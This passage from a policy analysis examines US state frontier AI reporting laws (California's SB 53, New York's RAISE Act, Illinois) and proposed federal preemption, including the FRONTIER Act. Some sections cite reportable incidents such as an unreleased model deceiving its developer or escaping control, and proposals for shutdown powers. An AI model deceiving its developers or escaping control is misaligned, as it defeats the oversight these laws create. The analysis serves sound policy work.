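| **Who can face that penalty?** | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers only |

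Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), DIGIT "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements", including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. DIGIT can probably impose these requirements too, because the same section authorizes it to adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act, though a developer might argue that it may only consider them.

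DIGIT could use this power to get fuller incident reports and internal-use summaries. It would have more trouble requiring reports of capability gains that are not critical safety incidents, because a court might decide that only the legislature can impose that requirement.

Both states can penalize a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited misleading statement, or breaking its own safety framework. The amount depends on how serious the violation is. If a company failed to send three quarterly summaries in a row, and a court imposed the maximum each time, it would owe $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $7 million in about five days. New York's Act also explicitly bars private citizens from using it to sue.

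According to the New York State Senate, the state's registration requirement bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day that it fails to file or to correct false information, which comes to $365,000 for a full year. The statement covers ownership and contacts rather than capabilities, and it must name three contacts for inquiries from DIGIT or other government bodies. If DIGIT shared those names, a federal official would know whom to ask about an alarming report.

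Attorneys general can also investigate without relying on these laws, as California did when it subpoenaed OpenAI. On November 17, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. EconoTimes reports that the unit was still hiring in mid-November.

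California may also get stronger powers. On November 18 the Governor published recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted Cal OES. If adopted, they would expand incident reporting, require companies to prepare ways of shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, so officials could act on an alarming report. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input, and would learn more about how far companies have automated their research.

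### Confidentiality and yearly reports

California and New York exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public records laws. California also exempts reports made by covered employees.

Both states also protect the summaries by limiting which officials can see them. The text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict access to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires "all reasonable precautions" and restricts access to personnel "authorized to know". New York's wording may therefore let a manager approve access for someone whose work does not require the information, which California's wording does not allow.

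These limits make sense because one office could soon hold summaries from every leading US developer, including details of models that nobody outside the companies has seen. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal these summaries, and more detailed ones would do more damage if stolen. Companies have some less defensible reasons to keep their summaries short, but they also have a legitimate one, since neither law sets a technical security standard for the office's computers.

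The public, and any federal official whom the states do not tell, will have to rely on yearly reports:

- **California:** From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It goes to the Legislature and the Governor.
- **New York:** DIGIT's annual reports begin on January 1, 2028. They must cover incidents and relevant developments, and may recommend changes to the Act. The recipients are the governor and legislative leaders, including the minority leaders and senior members of the technology committees.
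- **Illinois:** The first annual report is due on January 1, 2029, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

California and New York must leave out of their reports anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Neither state has to send its report to a federal agency.

California's first report could be revealing even if it contains only a number. If Cal OES reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026, the year of the Hugging Face breach, legislators would have good evidence that the definition is too narrow. If it reviewed two or three, they would learn that companies had disclosed incidents to the state that the public might not know about.

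But a yearly incident report, like the attorney general's report on employee disclosures, can come out almost a year after the event, so it cannot serve as a warning.

### Forwarding under California law

SB 53 lets the attorney general or Cal OES send reports of critical safety incidents and reports from covered employees to the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature and appropriate state agencies. It does not list internal-use summaries among the documents they may send.

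The most natural reading of the Act is that Cal OES is not allowed to forward the summaries. The Act leaves them out of the reports it lets the agency forward, and courts often infer that when legislators list what an official may do, they mean to exclude the rest. The omission also looks deliberate, because two paragraphs later the Act names all three kinds of report, including the summaries, when it exempts them from the public records law.

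There is a reasonable argument that Cal OES may forward the summaries to federal agencies. Nothing in the section expressly forbids it, and the public records exemption limits what the public can demand, not what one agency can tell another. The phrase "personnel with a specific need to know" is not expressly limited to Cal OES staff, and a federal evaluator about to test the same model has a clear need to know. But if agencies could already share these reports freely, the legislature had little reason to give them permission to share the other two kinds. A cautious state lawyer would probably advise Cal OES not to forward the summaries.

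Instead of sending a report to federal officials, Cal OES might tell them enough to prompt a question. For example, a Cal OES official could call CAISI, the federal testing center, and suggest that it ask a particular company about its newest internal model. It is unclear whether this would be lawful. The Act restricts access to "reports", which might not cover a spoken description, but the restriction would offer little protection if staff could describe a report's contents.

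Getting the developer's consent would avoid most of these difficulties. A company that has already written a summary for California could send a copy to CAISI with almost no extra work. Cal OES could add a checkbox to its portal asking for permission to share the summary. Because sharing would be voluntary, a company with something to hide could decline, but the state would learn which companies had declined.

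Because of the omission, whether the state may tell Washington about a danger depends on the kind of report that describes it. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into a power company's network without human help. If the model deceives the developer while doing so and the episode counts as a critical safety incident, Cal OES may tell Washington. If a member of the safety team reports the danger to the attorney general, the state may forward that report too. But if the developer describes the same ability in its quarterly summary, the state probably cannot share it. Arnold and Llerena call restrictions of this kind "confusing", because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

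California does not require officials to forward reports to the federal government, even when doing so is clearly lawful. The law sets no deadline, names no federal agency, and does not specify which reports are serious enough to send. When officials transmit a report, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. A danger to national security might be a reason to notify Washington immediately, but the wording is mainly about the risks of sharing a report and does not expressly require officials to consider the risk of withholding it.

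### Forwarding under New York and Illinois law

New York's Act gives the federal government a much better chance of seeing the reports, because it allows DIGIT to send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The Act does not name the federal government, but the phrase easily includes it and would also cover California and Illinois.

DIGIT may weigh the severity of an incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies, all of which can be reasons to share. It may also consider trade secrets and security but, unlike California, does not have to give them special weight. It must consider sending reports and summaries to New York's attorney general, but it has no similar instruction about federal agencies.

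From 2027, a federal official may be able to get information from New York that California cannot pass on. Most large developers will probably file internal-use summaries in both states, and it would be natural to send both the same document. If the first New York summaries arrive at the end of March 2027, DIGIT could lawfully forward one to CAISI the next day. This does not work for a model with no connection to New York. A company worried about federal attention could also write a shorter summary for New York, as long as it was not misleading.

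New York exempts forwarded reports from its own public records law, but it cannot decide how the federal Freedom of Information Act applies to them once they reach Washington. That Act's exemptions for confidential business information and properly classified material would probably protect most of what developers want kept confidential. Companies would still want a written promise of confidentiality from the federal agency before DIGIT sent anything.

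Illinois appears to be closer to California. Arnold and Llerena write that some state laws restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments, and warn that such information is far less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires annual independent audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Federal officials can read the redacted copy online, so they will not need Illinois to forward it. The developer keeps the unredacted version, which may contain the details federal officials most want, for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

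A report about an American model might also reach Washington from Europe. Arnold and Llerena note that the European Union's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. None of the states has publicly made such an agreement.

### Agreements with federal agencies and access to classified information

No publicly known agreement provides for Cal OES, DIGIT or the Illinois agency to send frontier AI reports to CAISI or a federal security agency, and no public record shows that a state has forwarded such a report. Either could have happened privately, particularly in California, where officials were already working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents of summer 2026. But an official who wanted to forward a report today would probably first have to find out whom to contact.

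California already sponsors public bodies' membership of the Multi-state Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments exchange warnings about cyber threats. The state advertises this membership on its SB 53 portal page, but nothing there suggests that AI reports will be shared through the center. The center would suit a warning that criminals were using a particular software flaw, but its audience is much too large for a confidential summary of an unreleased model.

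The White House's AI Action Plan called for a center to share intelligence about AI-related threats with operators of critical infrastructure, according to ML Strategies (2026), a government-relations firm. The center would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director. This is closer to what the states need, and state offices would be sensible members if the administration builds the center, but the plan as described concerns threats to infrastructure rather than what developers have found in their own models.

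Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. It could let states exchange confidential AI reports securely. DFS is a financial regulator, and New York already has the legal power to share, so the lack of a computer system would be a poor reason for delay. But the platform would mainly help states inform one another. Federal AI evaluators and intelligence agencies would need access too, and California and Illinois might be able to receive more than they could send.

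Politics could hinder any agreement. The Governor of California accuses the federal government of a "reckless failure" to oversee AI, and New York's governor has called President Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". State and federal cybersecurity staff may well cooperate anyway, but voluntary sharing is more likely to break down when their superiors are in open dispute.

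State staff do not need security clearances to read developers' reports, because a company's own report is not normally classified. But they might need clearances to interpret the reports, because Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified threshold for hacking ability. If a developer reported that a new model had solved 80% of a difficult hacking test, a federal official could not lawfully tell an uncleared Cal OES analyst whether that was above the threshold. The analyst would then have to decide how urgent the report was without the most useful comparison.

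State officials can obtain federal clearances, and those who work in homeland security often do. Cal OES has a homeland security deputy, and the Illinois recipient is partly a homeland security office. DIGIT is part of DFS, a financial regulator, where clearances are probably less common. An earlier version of New York's law would have sent developers' safety protocols to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to PYMNTS. Choosing DFS instead gave New York an experienced regulator but may have made contact with federal security agencies harder. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 53 requires the receiving office to employ anyone with a clearance, and it is unclear whether DIGIT does.

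### Whether state agencies can handle these reports

Arnold and Llerena doubt that states can deal with national security alone. They argue that a company has borne most of the cost of reporting once it has written the report, but the public gains little if the agency that receives it cannot act on it. They recommend more staff and expect states to need outside auditors and evaluators as well.

A capability report is especially hard to judge. Suppose a company reports in an internal-use summary that a model has doubled the speed of its research. An official would have to ask what the company measured, what earlier period it compared against, and how uncertain the result was. METR's specialists needed eleven weeks and access to Anthropic's internal data to answer such questions. A state employee with one page of text and no right to ask for more could hardly answer them in a brief review.

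But the states already have relevant experience. Emergency agencies take urgent calls at all hours and often have to act on first reports that turn out to be partly wrong. DFS supervises banks and insurers, which give it confidential information that could cause a panic if it leaked. It already requires many of them to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that developers will have. An AI laboratory skilled at evaluating models might be much worse at keeping companies' secrets or taking urgent reports at all hours.

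California and New York are also trying to obtain technical help. The Governor of California has ordered agencies to speed up two new laws, one on organizations that can independently verify the safety of AI systems and the other creating a state register of AI auditors. In November, New York opened a research center at Binghamton University where more than 80 scientists will study advanced AI, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) says the scientists will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they can produce dangerous results. DIGIT could ask these scientists what a worrying summary means, but it would first have to authorize them to see it. The scientists would also have no right to test an unreleased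 model without its developer's consent.

State offices may therefore be good at receiving and protecting reports but depend on others to interpret them. If so, the most important decision is which reports to send on, and how quickly. Ziosi and colleagues include sorting incident information by urgency (triage) among the early choices that "will ground how California manages risks for years to come". They also want California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

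Cal OES could simplify triage by listing in advance what it would forward at once. Obvious candidates are deception involving an unreleased model and any incident report that mentions a power grid or a biological weapon. A duty officer could then send the report to a named federal contact the same night, without first deciding whether the company was right about the risk. SB 53 already allows this for incident and employee reports. California would probably need to change the law to allow it for the internal-use summaries, where a sudden gain is most likely to appear. The smallest useful amendment would add those summaries to the list of documents that officials may send.

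## How federal preemption could end or replace the state channels

States can forward reports to the federal government only while developers have to report to the states. Congress can end those duties by statute, a court can strike them down as unconstitutional, and federal agencies can withhold money to press a state into dropping them. Whether the federal government would then learn more or less about frontier AI than it does now depends on what developers would have to tell it instead.

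### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

Under the Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. Congress can pass a statute that expressly bars states from regulating a subject. Even without such wording, a court will set aside a state law if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for state rules. These doctrines currently give little basis for challenging SB 53, because Congress has passed no frontier AI reporting law that it could conflict with.

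An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies, so it cannot repeal a state statute. An agency can override state law with a regulation if Congress has given it power over the subject, but Congress has not clearly given any agency that power over frontier AI. The privacy group EPIC contends that no agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), though that is slightly too broad as a general rule.

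President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. It did not declare any of them void. Instead, it gave instructions to several parts of the government:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to report information.
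- Commerce was also to deny states on that list part of the money from a $42.45 billion broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
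- White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress.

The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, and the White House published a legislative framework in March. No lawsuit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act is publicly known, either from the task force or from a company.

The FCC's assignment bears most directly on frontier reporting, because a federal disclosure standard could have replaced the state reports. But the FCC regulates communications, and a court might well decide that training an AI model is not communication. In 2024, federal courts also stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of how far their powers extend.

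Withholding money would not invalidate a state law either. Developers would still have to report to California unless the state repealed SB 53 or agreed not to enforce it. The order suggested making such agreements a condition of some grants. A state could challenge a condition that Congress had not authorized, or one unrelated to the grant's purpose. California would have a reasonable case against such a condition on broadband grants, because broadband has little to do with reports about unreleased AI models.

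### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, so a developer could argue that SB 53 violates it by forcing the developer to publish opinions about hypothetical disasters and to send others to the state in confidence.

Two decisions from 2024 make this a serious argument in California. The federal appeals court that covers the state found that the social media company X Corp. would probably win its challenge to a law requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. In a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, the same court ruled against a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. Businesses would have given those reports only to the state, on request, so SB 53's summaries may be open to the same challenge even though they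 are confidential.

California could reply that both laws made companies take positions on controversial speech, while SB 53 concerns the safety of a product. Governments have long required drug makers to report side effects and banks to report cyberattacks. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, allows a state to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. But the Court has since applied that rule more cautiously, and a court might not extend it to confidential reports that no customer reads.

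The reply works best for incident reports, because the date of a break-in and a short description of it are facts. A summary of catastrophic risk is more vulnerable, because it contains predictions on which experts disagree. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize only the assessments it has made. This limits what officials learn, but it may help the law in court, because the state does not force the developer to form an opinion. If California set minimum contents for these assessments, officials would learn more, but a free-speech challenge would become easier.

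A broad court ruling that reporting requirements violate developers' free speech rights would harm federal visibility more than preemption would, because the First Amendment also limits Congress. A federal law requiring the same risk summaries would face the same objection.

Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats the court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for state regulation. The original 2024 law concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the December order, it could push models to give false answers to avoid unequal results. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a developer change a model's answers, so a ruling against Colorado on that ground would do little to help someone challenging either law. A ruling that states cannot make developers document and disclose risks would help a challenger far more.

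### The interstate-commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that, even where Congress has not legislated, a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify.

In its March framework, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. This is a good argument for Congress to act, but it does not show that states must wait for Congress.

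A challenger would argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules affect work done in Texas. This objection is stronger against SB 53 than against the RAISE Act, which covers only models with some connection to New York. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farms in other states. The Court held that effects outside a state are not enough to invalidate a law that treats local and outside businesses alike.

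SB 53 treats in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and several of the largest developers are based in California. The burden is also modest, because a company can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline by filing in both states within 72 hours and reusing most of the text. A legal challenge would be stronger if more states passed laws with different definitions, or if California tried to enforce SB 53 against a company with no business there.

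### The moratorium that failed in 2025

Congress could avoid all these constitutional questions by passing a preemption statute. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws regulating AI. The Senate considered a version tied to federal funding, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

SB 53 was still a bill at the time, but the ban would have prevented California from enforcing it. The proposal contained no federal reporting duty, and the earlier federal scheme had ended in January, so developers would not have had to report on frontier AI to anyone.

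Republican lawmakers circulated preemption language again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed, and the president's December order followed within weeks.

### The June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act

In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, instead offered federal reporting in exchange for preemption. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June, then rewrote its frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The House received the bill on July 23 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

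The incident reports would be better than California's under either text:

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Theft of model weights** | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| **Loss of control** | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable | Reportable |
| **Deception of the developer** | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No separate category | Same as SB 53 |
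| **Normal deadline** | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Internal-use summaries** | Quarterly, or on another reasonable schedule | A channel for reports, but no schedule | Quarterly, or on a schedule the government accepts |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| **Length of preemption** | None | Three years | No end date |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of an unreleased model, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would probably count as loss of control, though the bill does not define that term either.

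#### Would state reporting stop under the June draft?

The June draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" all three.

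The draft preserved state laws on activities "upon or after" a model's deployment. California could have argued that this exception covered the duty to publish a transparency report when deploying a model. It might even have kept the internal-use summaries, because the preemption section defined deployment as making a model available for use and didn't require the user to be outside the company. A developer would have answered that this reading defeated the section's purpose.

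If the sponsors were right, the internal-use summaries, which are the state reports most likely to reveal a jump in capability, would have been replaced by something close to voluntary reporting. The draft would have required CAISI to set up a confidential channel for reports on internal risk, but it gave developers no deadline for using it.

The three-year limit offered some protection, since states could have enforced their laws again if Congress did not renew the ban. But the provision establishing CAISI would have expired after three years too, so the states would have had to restart their reporting just as CAISI, the federal recipient, lost its legal basis. New York's office depends on fees from developers, so it might have had no staff left by then.

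#### What would the FRONTIER Act replace?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from regulating disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and reports of safety incidents. Disclosure includes information about a model's capabilities that a developer gives a state, so the bar would cover the confidential summaries as well as the public documents.

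States could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "new" could cause years of litigation. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they took effect before the federal bill existed, or that a duty matching the federal one adds nothing new. Developers would cite the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. A court would give the text more weight than the sponsors' summary, so the outcome is hard to predict. If Congress wants to end the state duties, it should name them in the bill.

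If the sponsors' reading is correct, the federal government would receive much more than it does now. Besides incident reports and quarterly summaries, Commerce would get unredacted copies of published safety documents. It could also issue regulations requiring more detail in incident reports. A developer of any size that failed to report would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a report 30 days late could cost $30 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for the whole violation.

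Officials cannot easily check what a company writes, so the bill would also require each very large developer to hire an independent verification organization licensed by Commerce. The organization could see the company's unredacted records and systems, would have to consider models used only inside the company, and would report to Commerce at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

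A sudden gain in capability would still not count as an incident by itself. But a verifier who noticed one could report it to an official with the power to act, which no state channel allows.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable license. Even if Commerce met its deadline, the first verifier might not start work until about eighteen months after the bill became law.

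#### Where the FRONTIER Act would leave gaps

The preemption section has no delayed effective date, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up its system for receiving reports. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, state reporting could end that day and the federal system might not open until August 28. A developer that lost control of a model in April could have no agency to send an incident report to, though it would still have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours if lives were at immediate risk. Congress could prevent this gap by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal system is working.

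Another problem is the bill's compute threshold, which is 10^26 operations, as in the state laws. That threshold leaves out most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The bill would prevent states from closing this gap, and Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

The new office might also lack the money and expertise to use the reports it received. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill never mentions CAISI and does little to set up the office beyond defining the post of Under Secretary. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and special powers to hire technical experts. The FRONTIER Act dropped both. Congress could still provide the money in a separate spending bill, but a legal duty to review reports would achieve little without staff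 who understand them.

State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the law. This would keep the states involved, although the reports would go to the attorneys general rather than to Cal OES or New York's DIGIT office. This arrangement also depends on Commerce regulations that the bill permits but does not require, and a hostile or overworked Under Secretary might never write them.

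Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected workers who reported violations of federal AI law. California's protections could survive the omission, because the bill preempts duties to disclose information, not rules about how companies treat their staff. California's general whistleblower law also covers reports of federal violations, but employees in states with weaker protections would be worse off.

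The bill preserves general state laws that do not target AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws could probably continue.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal

In September, Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted that the negotiators had not published the bill's text.

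State reporting would probably stop under that plan, but it is unclear what would replace it. A duty to design a model carefully does not require a company to tell the government what the model can do. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the leading Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. The power to block a model would be useful only if compulsory testing began before release, and even then testing might miss models that a company kept for its own research.

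Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. Under it, the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, so it is not yet clear which state reports would survive. Good reporting matters even more under a rule that requires proof in court, because officials would need evidence before they could act.

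### Congress after the November elections

By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but as of mid-September the full House had not taken up any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

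Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so a law that ends state reporting needs either their leaders' consent or a change in who controls Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the mixture of state laws. President Trump can still veto a bill, so a law that imposes heavy federal duties needs either his signature or many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of each chamber required to override him.

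Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between Democrats who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation. A leading House Democrat had undercut the Obernolte-Trahan draft, and a party panel that included Representative Ted Lieu of California was already preparing AI policies for a Democratic majority.

House plans from November would keep stronger state laws, so federal law would set a minimum and states could require more. If Congress adopted the FRONTIER Act's incident rules on that basis, California's narrower, slower incident report would add little. New York could still use its rulemaking power to require more detailed summaries, and Illinois could keep its annual audits. How much the federal government would learn under these plans depends on the minimum they set, and it would learn nothing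 new from a law that merely left SB 53 in place.

### How a state could accept federal reporting

Federal reporting can replace some state reporting without preemption. SB 53 contains a federal-equivalence clause, and New York's amended Act has a similar one. California's works in three steps:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for incident reporting must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.
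2. A developer tells Cal OES that it intends to comply with the federal standard instead of the state's.
3. While the developer meets the federal standard, it counts as having met California's rules on incident reports. If it breaks the federal standard, it violates SB 53.

The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so a developer could, with the state's agreement, send its incident reports only to the federal government.

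The third step gives the clause unusual power because even voluntary federal guidance can qualify. Suppose CAISI published guidance asking developers to report any event on California's list, such as theft of weights or loss of control, within 72 hours. CAISI could not enforce it. But if Cal OES accepted the guidance and a large developer chose to use it, California's attorney general could sue that developer for failing to report to CAISI. The federal government would get an enforceable reporting channel without an act of Congress, at least for companies that opted in.

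Cal OES cannot make companies choose the federal standard. Companies would have some reason to choose it if they were already sharing incidents with CAISI and wanted to avoid writing a second report. They would have less reason if it were much stricter than California's 15-day rule.

No current federal arrangement appears to qualify under the clause, since none is publicly known to include a standard for reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act's reporting rules probably would qualify, since they are stricter than California's in almost every respect. But the clause would hardly matter if the Act had already ended the state duty to report.

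California's clause also applies only to incident reports, so a developer using it would still send its quarterly summaries of internal risk to Cal OES.

The arrangement could end as quickly as the old federal scheme did. If a new administration withdrew CAISI's guidance, Cal OES would have to revoke its regulation, and the ordinary state duty would return. Revocation could take weeks or months, and a company that discovered an incident in the meantime might argue that it had chosen the federal standard and could not violate it because it no longer existed. California would probably answer that the exemption applies only while a developer meets the federal requirements.

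Cal OES might also have received no incident reports for several years, so its staff would have little experience judging them and no records to compare a new case with. Reports from those years would be in federal files that the state might not be able to see. Cal OES could reduce the damage by accepting only a federal standard that gives the state a copy of each report.

### One national rule or state duties until it exists

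Supporters of a national rule usually begin by arguing that differing state laws burden companies. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That worry is fair for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier reporting, because only three states have frontier reporting laws, those laws share most of their wording, and small companies are exempt from the heaviest duties.

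The better argument for a national law is that federal officials are best able to act on a warning. The law could require developers to report to them directly and on the same day, so no state lawyer would have to decide whether forwarding the report is legal.

Several critics of the June draft accepted this exchange after the sponsors narrowed it. The Institute for Law & AI had written that the draft should not pass unchanged, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". In a later press release, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he noted some flaws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, also backs the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the group supports it because it limits preemption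 to catastrophic risk and leaves states their powers over privacy, child safety and consumer protection.

The main argument for keeping the state duties in the meantime is that the last federal scheme ended so easily. A federal statute would be harder to undo, but an administration could still leave the new office empty, write no regulations or leave reports unread. If the states had lost their own channels by then, nobody else in government would have a legal right to the information. Two sets of reports also let officials notice when a company has told one government something it left out for the other.

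If state and federal reporting both continued permanently, there would be more copies of each confidential summary for a foreign intelligence service to steal, and a company facing several regulators might write less in each report. These are good reasons to end the state duties once a federal office is receiving, reading and acting on reports of at least the same quality.

Congress could write that condition into the law. State duties would continue until the Secretary of Commerce certified that the federal system was open and staffed, and would resume automatically if the federal duty lapsed or the office stopped operating. Developers would have their single national rule only while the federal system was operating.
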